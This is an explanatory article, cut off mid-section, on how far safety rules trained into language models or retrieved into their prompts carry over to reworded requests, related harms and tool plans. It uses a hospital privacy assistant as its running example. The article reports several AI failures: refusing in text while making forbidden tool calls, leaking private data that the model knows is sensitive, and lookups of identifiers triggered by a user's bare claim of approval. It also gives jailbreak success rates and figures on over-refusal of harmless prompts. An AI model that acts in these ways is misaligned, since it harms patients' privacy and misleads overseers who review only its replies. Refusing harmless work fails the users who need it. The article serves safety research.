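# Safety rules trained into a language model and safety rules retrieved into its prompt: how far each carries over to related requests

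## What it means for a safety rule to be trained in or retrieved

Developers want large language models to follow safety rules, such as refusing to help with a weapon or keeping a patient's records private. Training can change a model so that it follows a rule without a reminder. Alternatively, a search system can retrieve the written rule when a request arrives and add it to the prompt. Users also send requests that the rule's writers did not foresee, and experiments have only partly shown how far each kind of rule carries over to them.

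### Weights, prompts and tools

A model's output depends on its weights and its prompt. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. Training adjusts the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The prompt is the text the model receives as input, and it changes with every request. It usually opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that runs the service.

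Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it "safety fine-tuning" when the aim is a safer model. The data may be requests paired with good answers, or scores that reward some answers and penalize others. Knowledge editing changes one fact or behaviour without retraining the model, either by altering weights or by adding text to the prompt.

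In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds passages relevant to the request in a store of documents, and the system adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The model's weights do not change. The practical appeal, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), is that an owner can update the store at any time, whereas fine-tuning requires access to the weights and can degrade abilities the model already had.

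A refusal is an answer in which the model declines a request. In a partial refusal, the model first declines and then supplies what the user wanted. A tool call is a structured command that a model uses to act on another system, for example to query a database or send an email. A model can refuse in its text while making a tool call that carries out the forbidden action, so testers have to check its text and its tool calls separately. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports 219 such cases across six models, all in runs whose system prompts stressed safety.

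A rule is *trained* when the model follows it because its weights changed, with nothing about the rule in the prompt. A rule is *retrieved* when a search step selects it, or examples of it, from a store and adds it to the prompt for a given request. Any rule in the prompt is an *in-context* rule, however it got there, and a rule in a fixed system prompt is the special case in which retrieval never misses. The same text can provide an in-context rule for one model and a trained rule for another. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), a teacher model answers with a policy document in its prompt, and a student model learns to answer the same way without the document.

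### A hospital assistant and its rule

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that can search patient records, query databases and send email. Its one rule is not to release identifiable patient records without a recorded approval. Roughly similar systems exist. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test for clinical agents, the agent uses one set of tools to read patient charts and another to search policy documents. The agent in *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026) attaches handling instructions to its reports. For each instruction, it cites a numbered passage from a summary of the privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

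The hospital's rule has the three parts that Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, ask for when a language model drafts a moderation policy: a condition (the answer would release an identifiable record), a decision (refuse), and a qualifier that limits the scope (unless somebody has recorded an approval). Five requests test the rule, and none has a recorded approval.

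- **Direct:** "Send me Maria Keller's full record."
- **Reworded:** "I'm tidying up the ward file. Give me everything on the woman in bed 12, name and date of birth included."
- **Related harm:** "Here is the anonymized research table. Match the rows to these newspaper notices and tell me who the people are."
- **Multi-step tool plan:** "Query last month's admissions, join them to the billing table by patient number, and email the result to this address."
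- **Harmless neighbour:** "How many patients did we treat last month in each age group?"

The re-identification request needs some argument, since the table contains no names, but US law supports counting it. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, from the US health department's Office for Civil Rights, sets out two ways to make patient data count as de-identified. One relies on a statistical expert, who must find no more than a very small risk that the recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or together with other available information, according to the summary in *De-Identified Health Information*. Matching rows to newspaper notices combines the data with other available information and produces an identifiable record.

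In the tool plan, the trouble is spread over the steps. The query is routine, the join puts names beside diagnoses, and only the email releases anything. The age-group count is there to catch a rule that reaches too far. (An age group with one patient in it would be a harder case, for the reason the legal standard gives.)

### Scope, generalization, locality and interference

The scope of a rule is the set of requests on which the rule should change what the model does. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defined scope for edits and singled out the inputs near its boundary. A hard in-scope input, such as a re-identification request, takes some reasoning to recognize. A hard out-of-scope input looks as if the edit applies to it when it does not. An extreme example from the hospital is "Send me Maria Keller's full record" on a day when an approval is on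 file, because the wording is identical to that of the direct request.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that the harm of an action lies in the relation between the authority it uses and the authority the user granted, and that no training can install action safety in the weights because the model's input does not contain the granted authority. This is only partly right for the hospital case. The weights cannot hold tomorrow's approvals, but training could still teach the assistant to check the approval log before any release, provided it has a tool for doing so.

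Scope is partly a matter of judgement. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous, and they define it by example, using one procedure to supply inputs the edit should affect and another to supply inputs it should not. Designers of safety tests also define a rule's scope when they choose requests, and they narrow it if they leave out re-identification.

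Now write many requests of each kind, so that each kind becomes a test set $D$. The compliance rate on $D$ is

$$C(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[f_r(x)\ \text{complies with}\ r\right],$$

where $f_r$ is the model with rule $r$ in force, and the bracket counts 1 for a compliant response and 0 otherwise. For tool plans the response includes the actions, so a polite refusal followed by a sent email is a violation. On direct requests the rate shows whether the rule took hold at all. *Generalization* is correct behaviour on in-scope requests that nobody used to train, edit or write the rule, which here means the rates on rewordings, related harms and tool plans. These are worth keeping apart: rates of 95%, 90% and 10% average to 65%, a figure that describes none of them.

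*Locality* is the rate of unchanged behaviour on a set $O$ of requests outside the scope:

$$L(O)=\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{x\in O}\mathbf{1}\left[f_r(x)\equiv f_0(x)\right],$$

where $f_0$ is the same model without the rule. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) uses a formula of this form for facts, where "unchanged" can mean the same predicted answer. For conduct the sign $\equiv$ has to be looser: the model answered both times or refused both times, and made equivalent tool calls.

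For a safety rule, the main locality failure is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. Compliance figures mean little without a check for over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything complies perfectly. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) compared four models on clearly harmful requests and on harmless requests that sound toxic. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 94% of the harmful requests, the highest share of the four, but it also refused every toxic-sounding request to which it gave a valid response. Locality compares a model only with its earlier state, so it misses over-refusal that predates the rule. If the assistant already refused to count patients by age before the rule was added, and still does, its locality is perfect even though the ward can't get the count it needs.

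The choice of $O$ can change the result substantially. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) tested SERAC, the editor that Mitchell and colleagues built, on questions that an edit should leave alone. SERAC preserved the original behaviour on 89.3% of questions about a neighbouring subject, but on only 33.1% of unrelated questions about the same subject as the edit. A locality test for the hospital should therefore use mostly requests about patients and records, since almost any method would score well on questions about the cafeteria.

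*Interference* occurs when one rule or edit weakens another or damages unrelated abilities. If the hospital adds a second rule, to answer emergency physicians without delay, the interference is the resulting drop in the first rule's compliance rate.

### How the tests of knowledge editing line up

Much of the evidence on generalization comes from experiments that edit facts in a model, and these experiments use similar tests. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) describe the three usual tests: efficacy (the model gives the new fact), paraphrase (it still gives the new fact when the question is reworded) and specificity (unrelated facts do not change). They argue that these tests miss the ripple effect, meaning the other facts that must change if the edited fact is true, and they built a benchmark of about 5,000 edits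 to test for it. The names of the tests vary between papers. *CaseEdit* (2025) lists reliability, generalization, locality and portability, where portability covers reasoning that depends on the edited fact.

| Editing test | Example, after the edit "Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami" | Safety test | Hospital request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy, or reliability | Which team does Messi play for? | Compliance on direct requests | Maria Keller's record |
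| Paraphrase | Messi is on the books of which club? | Compliance on reworded requests | The woman in bed 12 |
| Multi-hop inference, or portability | In which league does Messi play? | Compliance on related harms and tool plans | Re-identification; query, join, email |
| Specificity, or locality | Where was Messi born? | Unchanged behaviour outside the scope | Patients by age group |

Some of the finer criteria of Cohen and colleagues also apply to safety rules. Cohen and colleagues check that an edit about a person holds under that person's other names, and "the woman in bed 12" counts as such a name. They also check that adding one sibling to a person's family does not erase the others, just as a new privacy rule should not erase an old one.

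The match is loosest in the multi-hop row. Once a model has the fact that Messi plays for Inter Miami, it can infer his league from a fact it already has about the team. It can't get from "do not release records" to "do not re-identify people in anonymized data" in the same way, because that step depends on the rule's purpose. Tool plans differ from multi-hop questions in another way, because the model takes several actions and receives new results between them. Success on multi-hop questions about facts is therefore at best a hint of how well a model will extend a safety rule to a related request or apply it throughout a tool plan.

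### Knowing a rule and acting on it

Editing a fact into a model succeeds once the model states the fact, but a safety rule must also be followed, which is harder than stating it. Testers can call a rule *known* if the model answers questions about it correctly, for instance by labelling a proposed action as forbidden. The model *acts on* the rule if its own answers and tool calls comply with it.

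A model can know a safety rule and still fail to follow it. In *Privacy in Action*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a prompt that told it to respect privacy. It labelled private information as sensitive 98.0% of the time but still leaked private details in 33.1% of cases. When it leaked, its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy and dealt only with finishing the task, so some leaks seem to happen because the model doesn't consider privacy while it works. A prompt that made it list each flow of information and judge it before acting cut the leak rate to 8.3%. Of the 36 leaks that remained for another model, DeepSeek-R1, 18 came from a wrong judgement, and 11 occurred because the model judged correctly but failed to apply its judgement.

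Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the cause inside three open-weight models. They used actions that were feasible but against policy, and found cases in which a model judged an action "block" and preferred it anyway. The information needed to tell safe from unsafe could still be read from the model's internal state as it chose. But when the researchers pushed that state toward the "block" judgement, the preference for the action moved less than 11% as much as when they pushed on the action directly. They measured the probability the model gave to candidate actions, not actions it carried out, so the size of the effect in live use is uncertain.

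Rules unrelated to conduct show a similar pattern. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, traced rules of mathematics and physics through four models. Formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule depended most on early layers, while worked numerical examples depended most on middle layers. An edit can therefore change how a model states a rule without changing how it applies the rule.

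Mittal asked models for their own safety rules and then tested whether they followed those rules. Consistency scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.245 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.80 for o4-mini. The low scores may be somewhat too low, since a keyword check counted any substantial answer without a refusal phrase as compliance with the harmful request.

### Missing a rule and disobeying it

A retrieved rule can fail before the model reads a word of it. SERAC makes the division explicit: one component decides whether a stored edit applies to the input, and another works out what the answer should then be. For any retrieved rule the compliance rate splits in the same way,

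$$C = p\,a + (1-p)\,b,$$

where $p$ is the share of in-scope requests for which the search puts the rule in the prompt, $a$ is the compliance rate when the rule is there, and $b$ is the rate when it is missing. The last term is whatever the model's training supplies unaided. Take invented figures for the hospital: $p=0.9$, $a=0.8$, $b=0.3$. Compliance is then 75%. Perfect search would raise it only to 80%, while perfect obedience to rules in the prompt would raise it to 93%. With other figures the advice reverses, and a test that reports only $C$ cannot show which repair is worth making. A log of prompts can, because it shows for each failure whether the rule was present.

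Rewording a request can lower $p$ in particular. Search by matching words handles paraphrase poorly, as Tang and colleagues note, and the request about the woman in bed 12 shares almost no words with the hospital's rule.

Once a rule is retrieved into the prompt, it can have a large effect without any change to the model's weights. Wu and colleagues had a fixed model judge advertisements against a written policy. On financial claims, the model's F1 score (which penalizes both missed violations and false alarms, with 1 as the maximum) was 0.50 without the relevant policy section and 0.83 with the experts' version of it. The experiment tested only judgement, though, and it is harder for a model to follow a rule in its own actions.

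The study closest to the hospital case tests only whether models obey a policy, because the policy was in the prompt in every trial. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, ran 374,000 trials in which five models handled clinical tasks on synthetic patients and could call a tool that returned direct identifiers. On tasks that did not need identifiers, three of the models called the tool in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials under the strictest of four policies. Across the three stricter policies, those models made the needless call in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials after a plain request, and in 43% to 76% when the user merely asserted that the workflow had approval. These figures count lookups, many of which left no identifier in the final answer, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed those lookups.

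The other two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made no needless calls under the two strictest policies. But under the second-strictest policy, Claude Opus 4.8 also skipped 15.4% of the lookups that other tasks required. This is a failure of locality, like a doctor in the hospital example who has an approval on file but cannot get the record.

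## How training and editing write a rule into the weights

Developers have three main ways to write a rule into a model's weights. They can fine-tune the model on safe answers, train it on pairs of better and worse answers, or calculate a single edit and add it to one matrix. Each method changes how the model responds to particular inputs instead of storing the rule as a sentence. How far the change carries over to other inputs depends on how the model represents them internally.

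### Fine-tuning on safe answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses requests paired with answers worth imitating. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a request $x$ and a safe answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

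where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. The loss is zero if the model is certain to give the safe answer, and it grows as that answer becomes less likely. Training nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In the hospital, $x$ might be "Send me Maria Keller's full record" and $y$ "I can't release that without a recorded approval."

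Training on one request affects another only because both pass through the same weights. Consider one weight matrix $W$, which turns an input vector $k$ into an output $Wk$. Let $g$ be the direction in which that output should move to make the safe answer more likely. At one token, a training step adds $\eta\, g k^\top$ to the matrix, where $\eta$ is a small step size. If another request produces the vector $k'$ at the same matrix, its output moves by $\eta\, g\,(k^\top k')$. This formula has no term for the rule itself. The product $k^\top k'$ is large when the two vectors point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. This is only a sketch, because real training adds up many such steps across many layers, and the vectors change as it proceeds. But it explains why a fine-tuned refusal should carry over best to requests that the model already represents similarly to the ones it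 was trained on.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) used artificial text generated from a grammar to measure how strongly the weight change from safety fine-tuning acted on different inputs. The effect was largest on plainly unsafe inputs and shrank when the researchers turned the same inputs into jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a refusal. The weight change acted on the model so that its output lay mostly in directions the earlier weights had left unused. At least in that setting, fine-tuning seems to have added a refusal without erasing the old behaviour.

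### Training on preference pairs

A pair of answers carries information that a single good answer lacks, since it also includes an example of what to avoid. The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback: developers fit a separate reward model to people's preferences, then train the language model to earn high reward without drifting far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. For each request $x$, their method (DPO) takes a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$ and minimizes

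$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs in the data.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually after supervised fine-tuning.
- The ratio $\rho(y_w)$ measures how much likelier the preferred answer has become since then, and $\rho(y_l)$ does the same for the dispreferred answer.
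- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the two logarithms, multiplied by $\beta$, into a number from 0 to 1, and the loss falls as that number approaches 1.
- $\beta$ sets how much a given shift away from the reference model counts. With a large $\beta$, a small shift is enough to satisfy the loss.

At the start of training both ratios equal 1, the gap is 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5\approx 0.69$. If the model then doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the disclosure, the loss drops to 0.22 with $\beta=1$. With $\beta=0.1$ it drops only to 0.63, so training keeps widening the gap.

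The formula comes from the reinforcement-learning objective. For any reward $r$, the model that best balances reward against drift satisfies $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The $Z$ term depends only on the request, so it cancels in any comparison of two answers to that request, and the log-ratio can replace the reward. Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with most weight on the pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

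Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the dispreferred one's probability falls faster. This can weaken or undo a safety rule, even when the training is meant to strengthen it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes using DPO solely to train two models to refuse unsafe prompts. The models had written the answer pairs themselves, and for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Making the dispreferred refusal less likely had also made the similar, preferred one less likely, and some of the lost probability went to compliant answers. A hospital that trains this way would do better to pair a refusal with a disclosure than with a clumsier refusal.

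In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined how supervised fine-tuning and DPO changed Mistral-7B. They trained a probe to score the toxicity of one layer's weights. Both methods left that score almost unchanged but considerably shifted the signals entering the layer. The researchers hypothesize that the training steers inputs around the harmful weights, which another malicious input could still activate.

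### Calculating an edit: the ROME update

Locate-and-edit methods identify a place in the network that matters for a fact and calculate a change to the weights there, instead of training the model gradually. The best-known example is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. ROME changes the second of the MLP's two matrices. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix $W$ as a memory that maps a vector $k$, the *key*, to a vector $Wk$, the *value*.

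To decide where to edit, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts the model knew, such as the location of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The paper then kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. MLPs contributed more to this recovery than attention did.

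The edit itself takes three steps. Take again the change "Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami".

1. Find the key $k_*$. Run the model on short texts that end in "Lionel Messi" and average the vector that reaches $W$ at the last token of the name. Using many random openings makes the average less dependent on context.
2. Find the value $v_*$. Search for an output vector that makes the model predict "Inter Miami" when it replaces the normal output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Lionel Messi is a" close to the old ones, so that he remains a footballer.
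3. Write the pair into the matrix:

$$\hat W = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The new matrix returns exactly $v_*$ when it receives $k_*$. The update adds one column times one row, a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. The columns of $K$ are keys collected from Wikipedia text, and $C=KK^\top$ is their (uncentred) covariance, so $C$ describes which directions ordinary text uses heavily. Many matrices would return $v_*$ for $k_*$, and using $C^{-1}$ gives the one that changes the outputs for the Wikipedia keys least, in total squared error.

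Edits can succeed at many layers, so the "locate" step matters less than its name implies. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that ROME's average score for producing the new fact in GPT-J was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. The choice of layer may still affect how far an edit carries over, since Meng and colleagues found that edits to the middle layers carried over best to paraphrases.

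### A two-dimensional example

For any other key $k$, the update can be rearranged as

$$\hat Wk=Wk+s(k)\,(v_*-Wk_*),\qquad s(k)=\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The number $s(k)$ is how strongly the edit applies at $k$. For example, suppose the keys have two entries, $C$ is the identity matrix, and the edit is at $k_*=(1,0)$. Then $s(k)$ is the first entry of $k$. Suppose also that $W$ returns each key unchanged before the edit, and that the new value is $v_*=(1,1)$.

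| Key | Strength of the edit | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 1.4) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

If (0.8, 0.6) is the key for "Leo Messi", the edit generalizes to the nickname, which gets 80% of the change. That may well be enough to switch the answer. But if (0.8, 0.6) is the key for "Cristiano Ronaldo", the same 80% pushes Ronaldo towards Miami as well. The update depends only on the numbers in the key, so the similarity that extends an edit to a rewording also extends it to a neighbour that should stay unchanged.

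An edit can therefore succeed on both counts only if every rewording lies closer to the edited key than any neighbour does. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) states this condition as formal bounds on $k^\top C^{-1}k_*$, a similarity adjusted for the covariance. The similarity must stay above a minimum for equivalent inputs and below a maximum for unrelated ones. Keys in LLaMA-2 often broke both bounds. Rephrasing a subject, such as writing "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", usually cut the similarity from 1.0 to less than 0.4, while one of the closest matches to Michael Jordan's key came from a passage about career assists that ended with the word "Kobe".

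The measured trade-off between changing the answer to paraphrases and preserving facts about neighbouring subjects depends on the test. Meng and colleagues compared editors on GPT-2 XL by checking whether the model gave the old or new answer a higher probability. After ROME edits, the new answer won on 96.4% of paraphrases, and neighbouring subjects kept their correct answer in 75.4% of cases, against 78.1% before any edit. Plain fine-tuning on the new fact succeeded on 87.9% of paraphrases but preserved the correct answer for only 40.4% of neighbours. Fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the weight change preserved 70.3% of neighbours but succeeded on only 48.7% of paraphrases. ROME avoided most of the trade-off by this measure. Yan and colleagues required the new answer to be the model's top choice, and on LLaMA-2 ROME then scored 100% on the original wording but 61% on rephrased subjects.

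The covariance protects ordinary text but can make the edit more sensitive to rewording, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose ordinary text uses the first direction heavily and the second rarely, so that $C$ has 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal, and the edit moves to $k_*=(0.8,0.6)$. At (1, 0), a typical key, the strength is 0.8 with the identity matrix and only 0.19 with $C$. But if a new wording shifts the key by 0.1 in the rare direction, the strength changes by 0.14 with $C$, compared with 0.06 with the identity matrix.

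Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, argue that this amplification explains why edited models fail on questions and instructions. They studied an editing method derived from ROME that writes several facts about one subject at once. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the keys for a statement, a question and an instruction about the same fact had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. The update still turned these small differences into an average output shift of 26.1, above the limit of 23.3 for preserving the new answer. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix reduced the shift to 17.4.

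They also consider the covariance unnecessary for locality, since keys for different subjects had a similarity of only about 0.04. That inference is less secure, because *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives that an edit leaves other stored facts untouched only if their keys are perpendicular to the edited one after the covariance adjustment. A few keys can be close to the edited one even when the average similarity is low, and Yan and colleagues looked for such keys. Still, the editor that Liu and colleagues built with the identity matrix and trained on varied phrasings scored 63.3% on locality, against 63.8% for the method it improved on, so any extra damage was too small for that test to detect.

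### Why a refusal has no subject to edit

ROME takes its key from the last token of a subject's name, but a rule about conduct has no such name. If the hospital made an edit at "Maria Keller", it would protect one patient and might also block a request to send her the visiting hours. An edit at "record" would cover more patients, but also the ward's record for hand-washing. The request about the woman in bed 12 contains neither phrase. In the tool plan, the violation depends on where the email goes and on the lack of a logged approval, and no single word in the request represents that combination.

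Wang and colleagues left ROME out of their detoxification experiments because it needs an explicit entity. Attack prompts often run to several sentences with no clear subject, and whether an answer is harmful depends on its meaning in context. Their editor, DINM, chooses which layer to edit by comparing how the model represents a safe and an unsafe answer. *CounterMoral* (2026) uses a simpler workaround, applying ROME to moral judgements by reading the key at the last token of the phrase that describes the action. This can work when a sentence names the action openly, but people who want a model to break its rules tend not to name it.

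### How the training method shapes refusal

Fine-tuning and preference training need no subject token, so they are the usual ways to train refusals, but they produce different refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, September 2026) compares three training methods on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, which had received no instruction training. The first method was supervised fine-tuning. The second added written reasoning about whether the request was harmful before each answer. The third was ORPO, which learns from preference pairs as DPO does but needs no reference model. The study did not test DPO.

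The researchers measured how often jailbreaks succeeded on two sets of harmful prompts, and how often the models refused harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed (%) | StrongREJECT attacks that succeed (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (base) | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
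| | Supervised | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | With reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None (base) | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | Supervised | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | With reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | None (base) | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | Supervised | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | With reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

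Supervised fine-tuning did worst overall, stopping fewer attacks than ORPO on every model and refusing more harmless prompts. Gemma trained with reasoning refused almost no harmless prompts, but 38.6% of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it. The StrongREJECT set partly tests rewording, because it includes disguises such as role play, with 60 prompts of each kind. After supervised fine-tuning, role-play prompts still succeeded against Llama 65% of the time. Qwen had more trouble with encoded text, and even after ORPO, 18.3% of harmful prompts with their vowels removed succeeded against it.

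To compare the refusals internally, the researchers computed a *refusal direction* for each model, the difference between its average internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. In all three models, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. The researchers also swapped internal states between runs on harmful and harmless prompts to find which parts of the model affect refusal. In Llama after supervised fine-tuning, the strongest effect came from one attention head (a unit within an attention block), which worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it came from an MLP that supported refusal, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. The architecture also mattered, since MLPs had the strongest effect in Qwen after every training method.

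Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, and not only the data, shapes how a model computes a refusal. However, ORPO needs pairs, so its training set had 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000, and training with reasoning added text written by GPT-4o. These differences weaken any claim that ORPO's lower attack rates come from its loss alone. The comparison of directions is stronger evidence, because supervised fine-tuning and training with reasoning used the same prompts, yet their directions differed more than those of supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, which used different prompt sets. It is unclear whether the cause is the reasoning as a method or the added text. The models are also small by current standards, and two runs of the same ORPO-trained Gemma differed on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

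A different experiment gives ORPO some support. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives, including DPO, on the same data to see how much safety a model loses when developers fine-tune it on harmless material. With small amounts of training, the objective made little difference to robustness. With larger amounts, supervised and preference-based training generally made models more vulnerable to attack as they became more capable, and ORPO was among the objectives that limited this increase in vulnerability.

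The conflict between rewordings and neighbours also occurs in trained refusals. Nguyen and colleagues tried to reduce over-refusal by pushing a model's internal state away from its refusal direction as it answered. In Qwen after supervised fine-tuning, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, but successful attacks rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. In Gemma after ORPO, over-refusal fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while successful attacks rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. Each result comes from a single run, but the gap between the models suggests that some trained refusals separate harmful requests from harmless neighbours much better than others.

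## How a retrieved rule reaches the model's answer

Whether a retrieved rule carries over to a related request depends first on a search program, then on the model. The program converts each stored rule and some text from the request into vectors, called *embeddings*. It ranks the rules by how closely the direction of their vectors matches that of the request's vector, then adds the top few to the prompt. Some programs match words instead, or combine the two methods. Once a rule is in the prompt, the model still has to identify it as relevant and follow it.

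Similarity therefore matters for a retrieved rule as it does for a trained refusal, but the comparison happens outside the network. An engineer can log the similarity scores, see which rule ranked first and adjust the search without changing the model.

### What the search compares with the rules

The simplest systems embed the user's request unchanged. This should work for "Send me Maria Keller's full record", since the request and the hospital's rule are both plainly about releasing records. The request about the woman in bed 12 is mostly about tidying a ward file, so its vector may lie closer to a rule on filing than to the one on releasing records.

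The system could search for rules once for the whole tool plan or before each tool call. An embedding of the whole plan mixes admissions, billing and email. If the system searched before each call, the query and the join would look routine, but the email call would contain an address and a table of patients, which is much closer to what the rule forbids. This would require a search at every step instead of one for the whole plan.

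The query is often the weak point in retrieval. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) shows this for a task unrelated to safety, matching facts to concepts in a taxonomy. When the researchers replaced each query with the label and definition of the right concept, the search returned that concept in its top ten every time. This result is an upper bound, because nobody has the right rule's wording in advance. But it suggests that restating a request in the rule's terms would usually let a search find the rule.

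Retrieval can also use what the system knows about the situation. *RIMRULE* (2026) retrieves rules that help agents use tools correctly, based on both the request and the available tools. It first discards tool rules that don't match those tools. Then it ranks the rest by comparing structured fields, because ordinary sentence embeddings work poorly when wording varies. A hospital could file its release rule under every tool that sends data out. The rule would then pass the first step whenever the assistant could send email, whatever the user had written, but it would still have to rank high enough in the second.

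### Why the most similar rule may be the wrong one

A similarity search matches texts by topic, but a rule applies when the request meets its condition. *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) gives the example of a Wikipedia sentence that calls Hamas a "militant organization". A similarity search returned advice on describing political movements. The rule that applied, about stating disputed descriptions in Wikipedia's own voice, ranked low because it shared few words with the sentence.

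One test compared two ways of choosing rules for Qwen3-30B to use in rewriting 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged as not neutral. The rules came from splitting Wikipedia's neutrality policy into short pieces. The rewrite fixed the problem in 54.2% of cases when rules were chosen by similarity, and in 64.5% when a language model checked, rule by rule, whether the sentence met the condition. The gap is only 11 sentences, and another language model did the scoring. In a second comparison, with DeepSeek-V4 doing the rewriting, the rate was also lower when rules were chosen for being "relevant" (63.6%) than when they were chosen because their conditions held (68.2%).

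Checking every rule separately takes one model call per rule per request and requires conditions that a model can judge. When Sun and colleagues skipped the step that made vague rules concrete, leaving in triggers such as "when appropriate", the rate again dropped to 63.6%. For example, the hospital's system can check "unless somebody has recorded an approval" but not "handle patient data responsibly".

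Ranking gets harder as the store grows. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with invented rules that no model could already know, such as "if X is happy, then X will go to the forest". An embedding search returned exactly as many rules as each question needed, and it found 54% of the right ones in a store of 100 rules, 36% in a store of 1,000 and 22% in a store of 10,000. A hospital's policies would probably be easier to find, because these abstract rules share little wording with the questions. But a larger store still contains more rules that resemble the right one.

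### How many rules to insert

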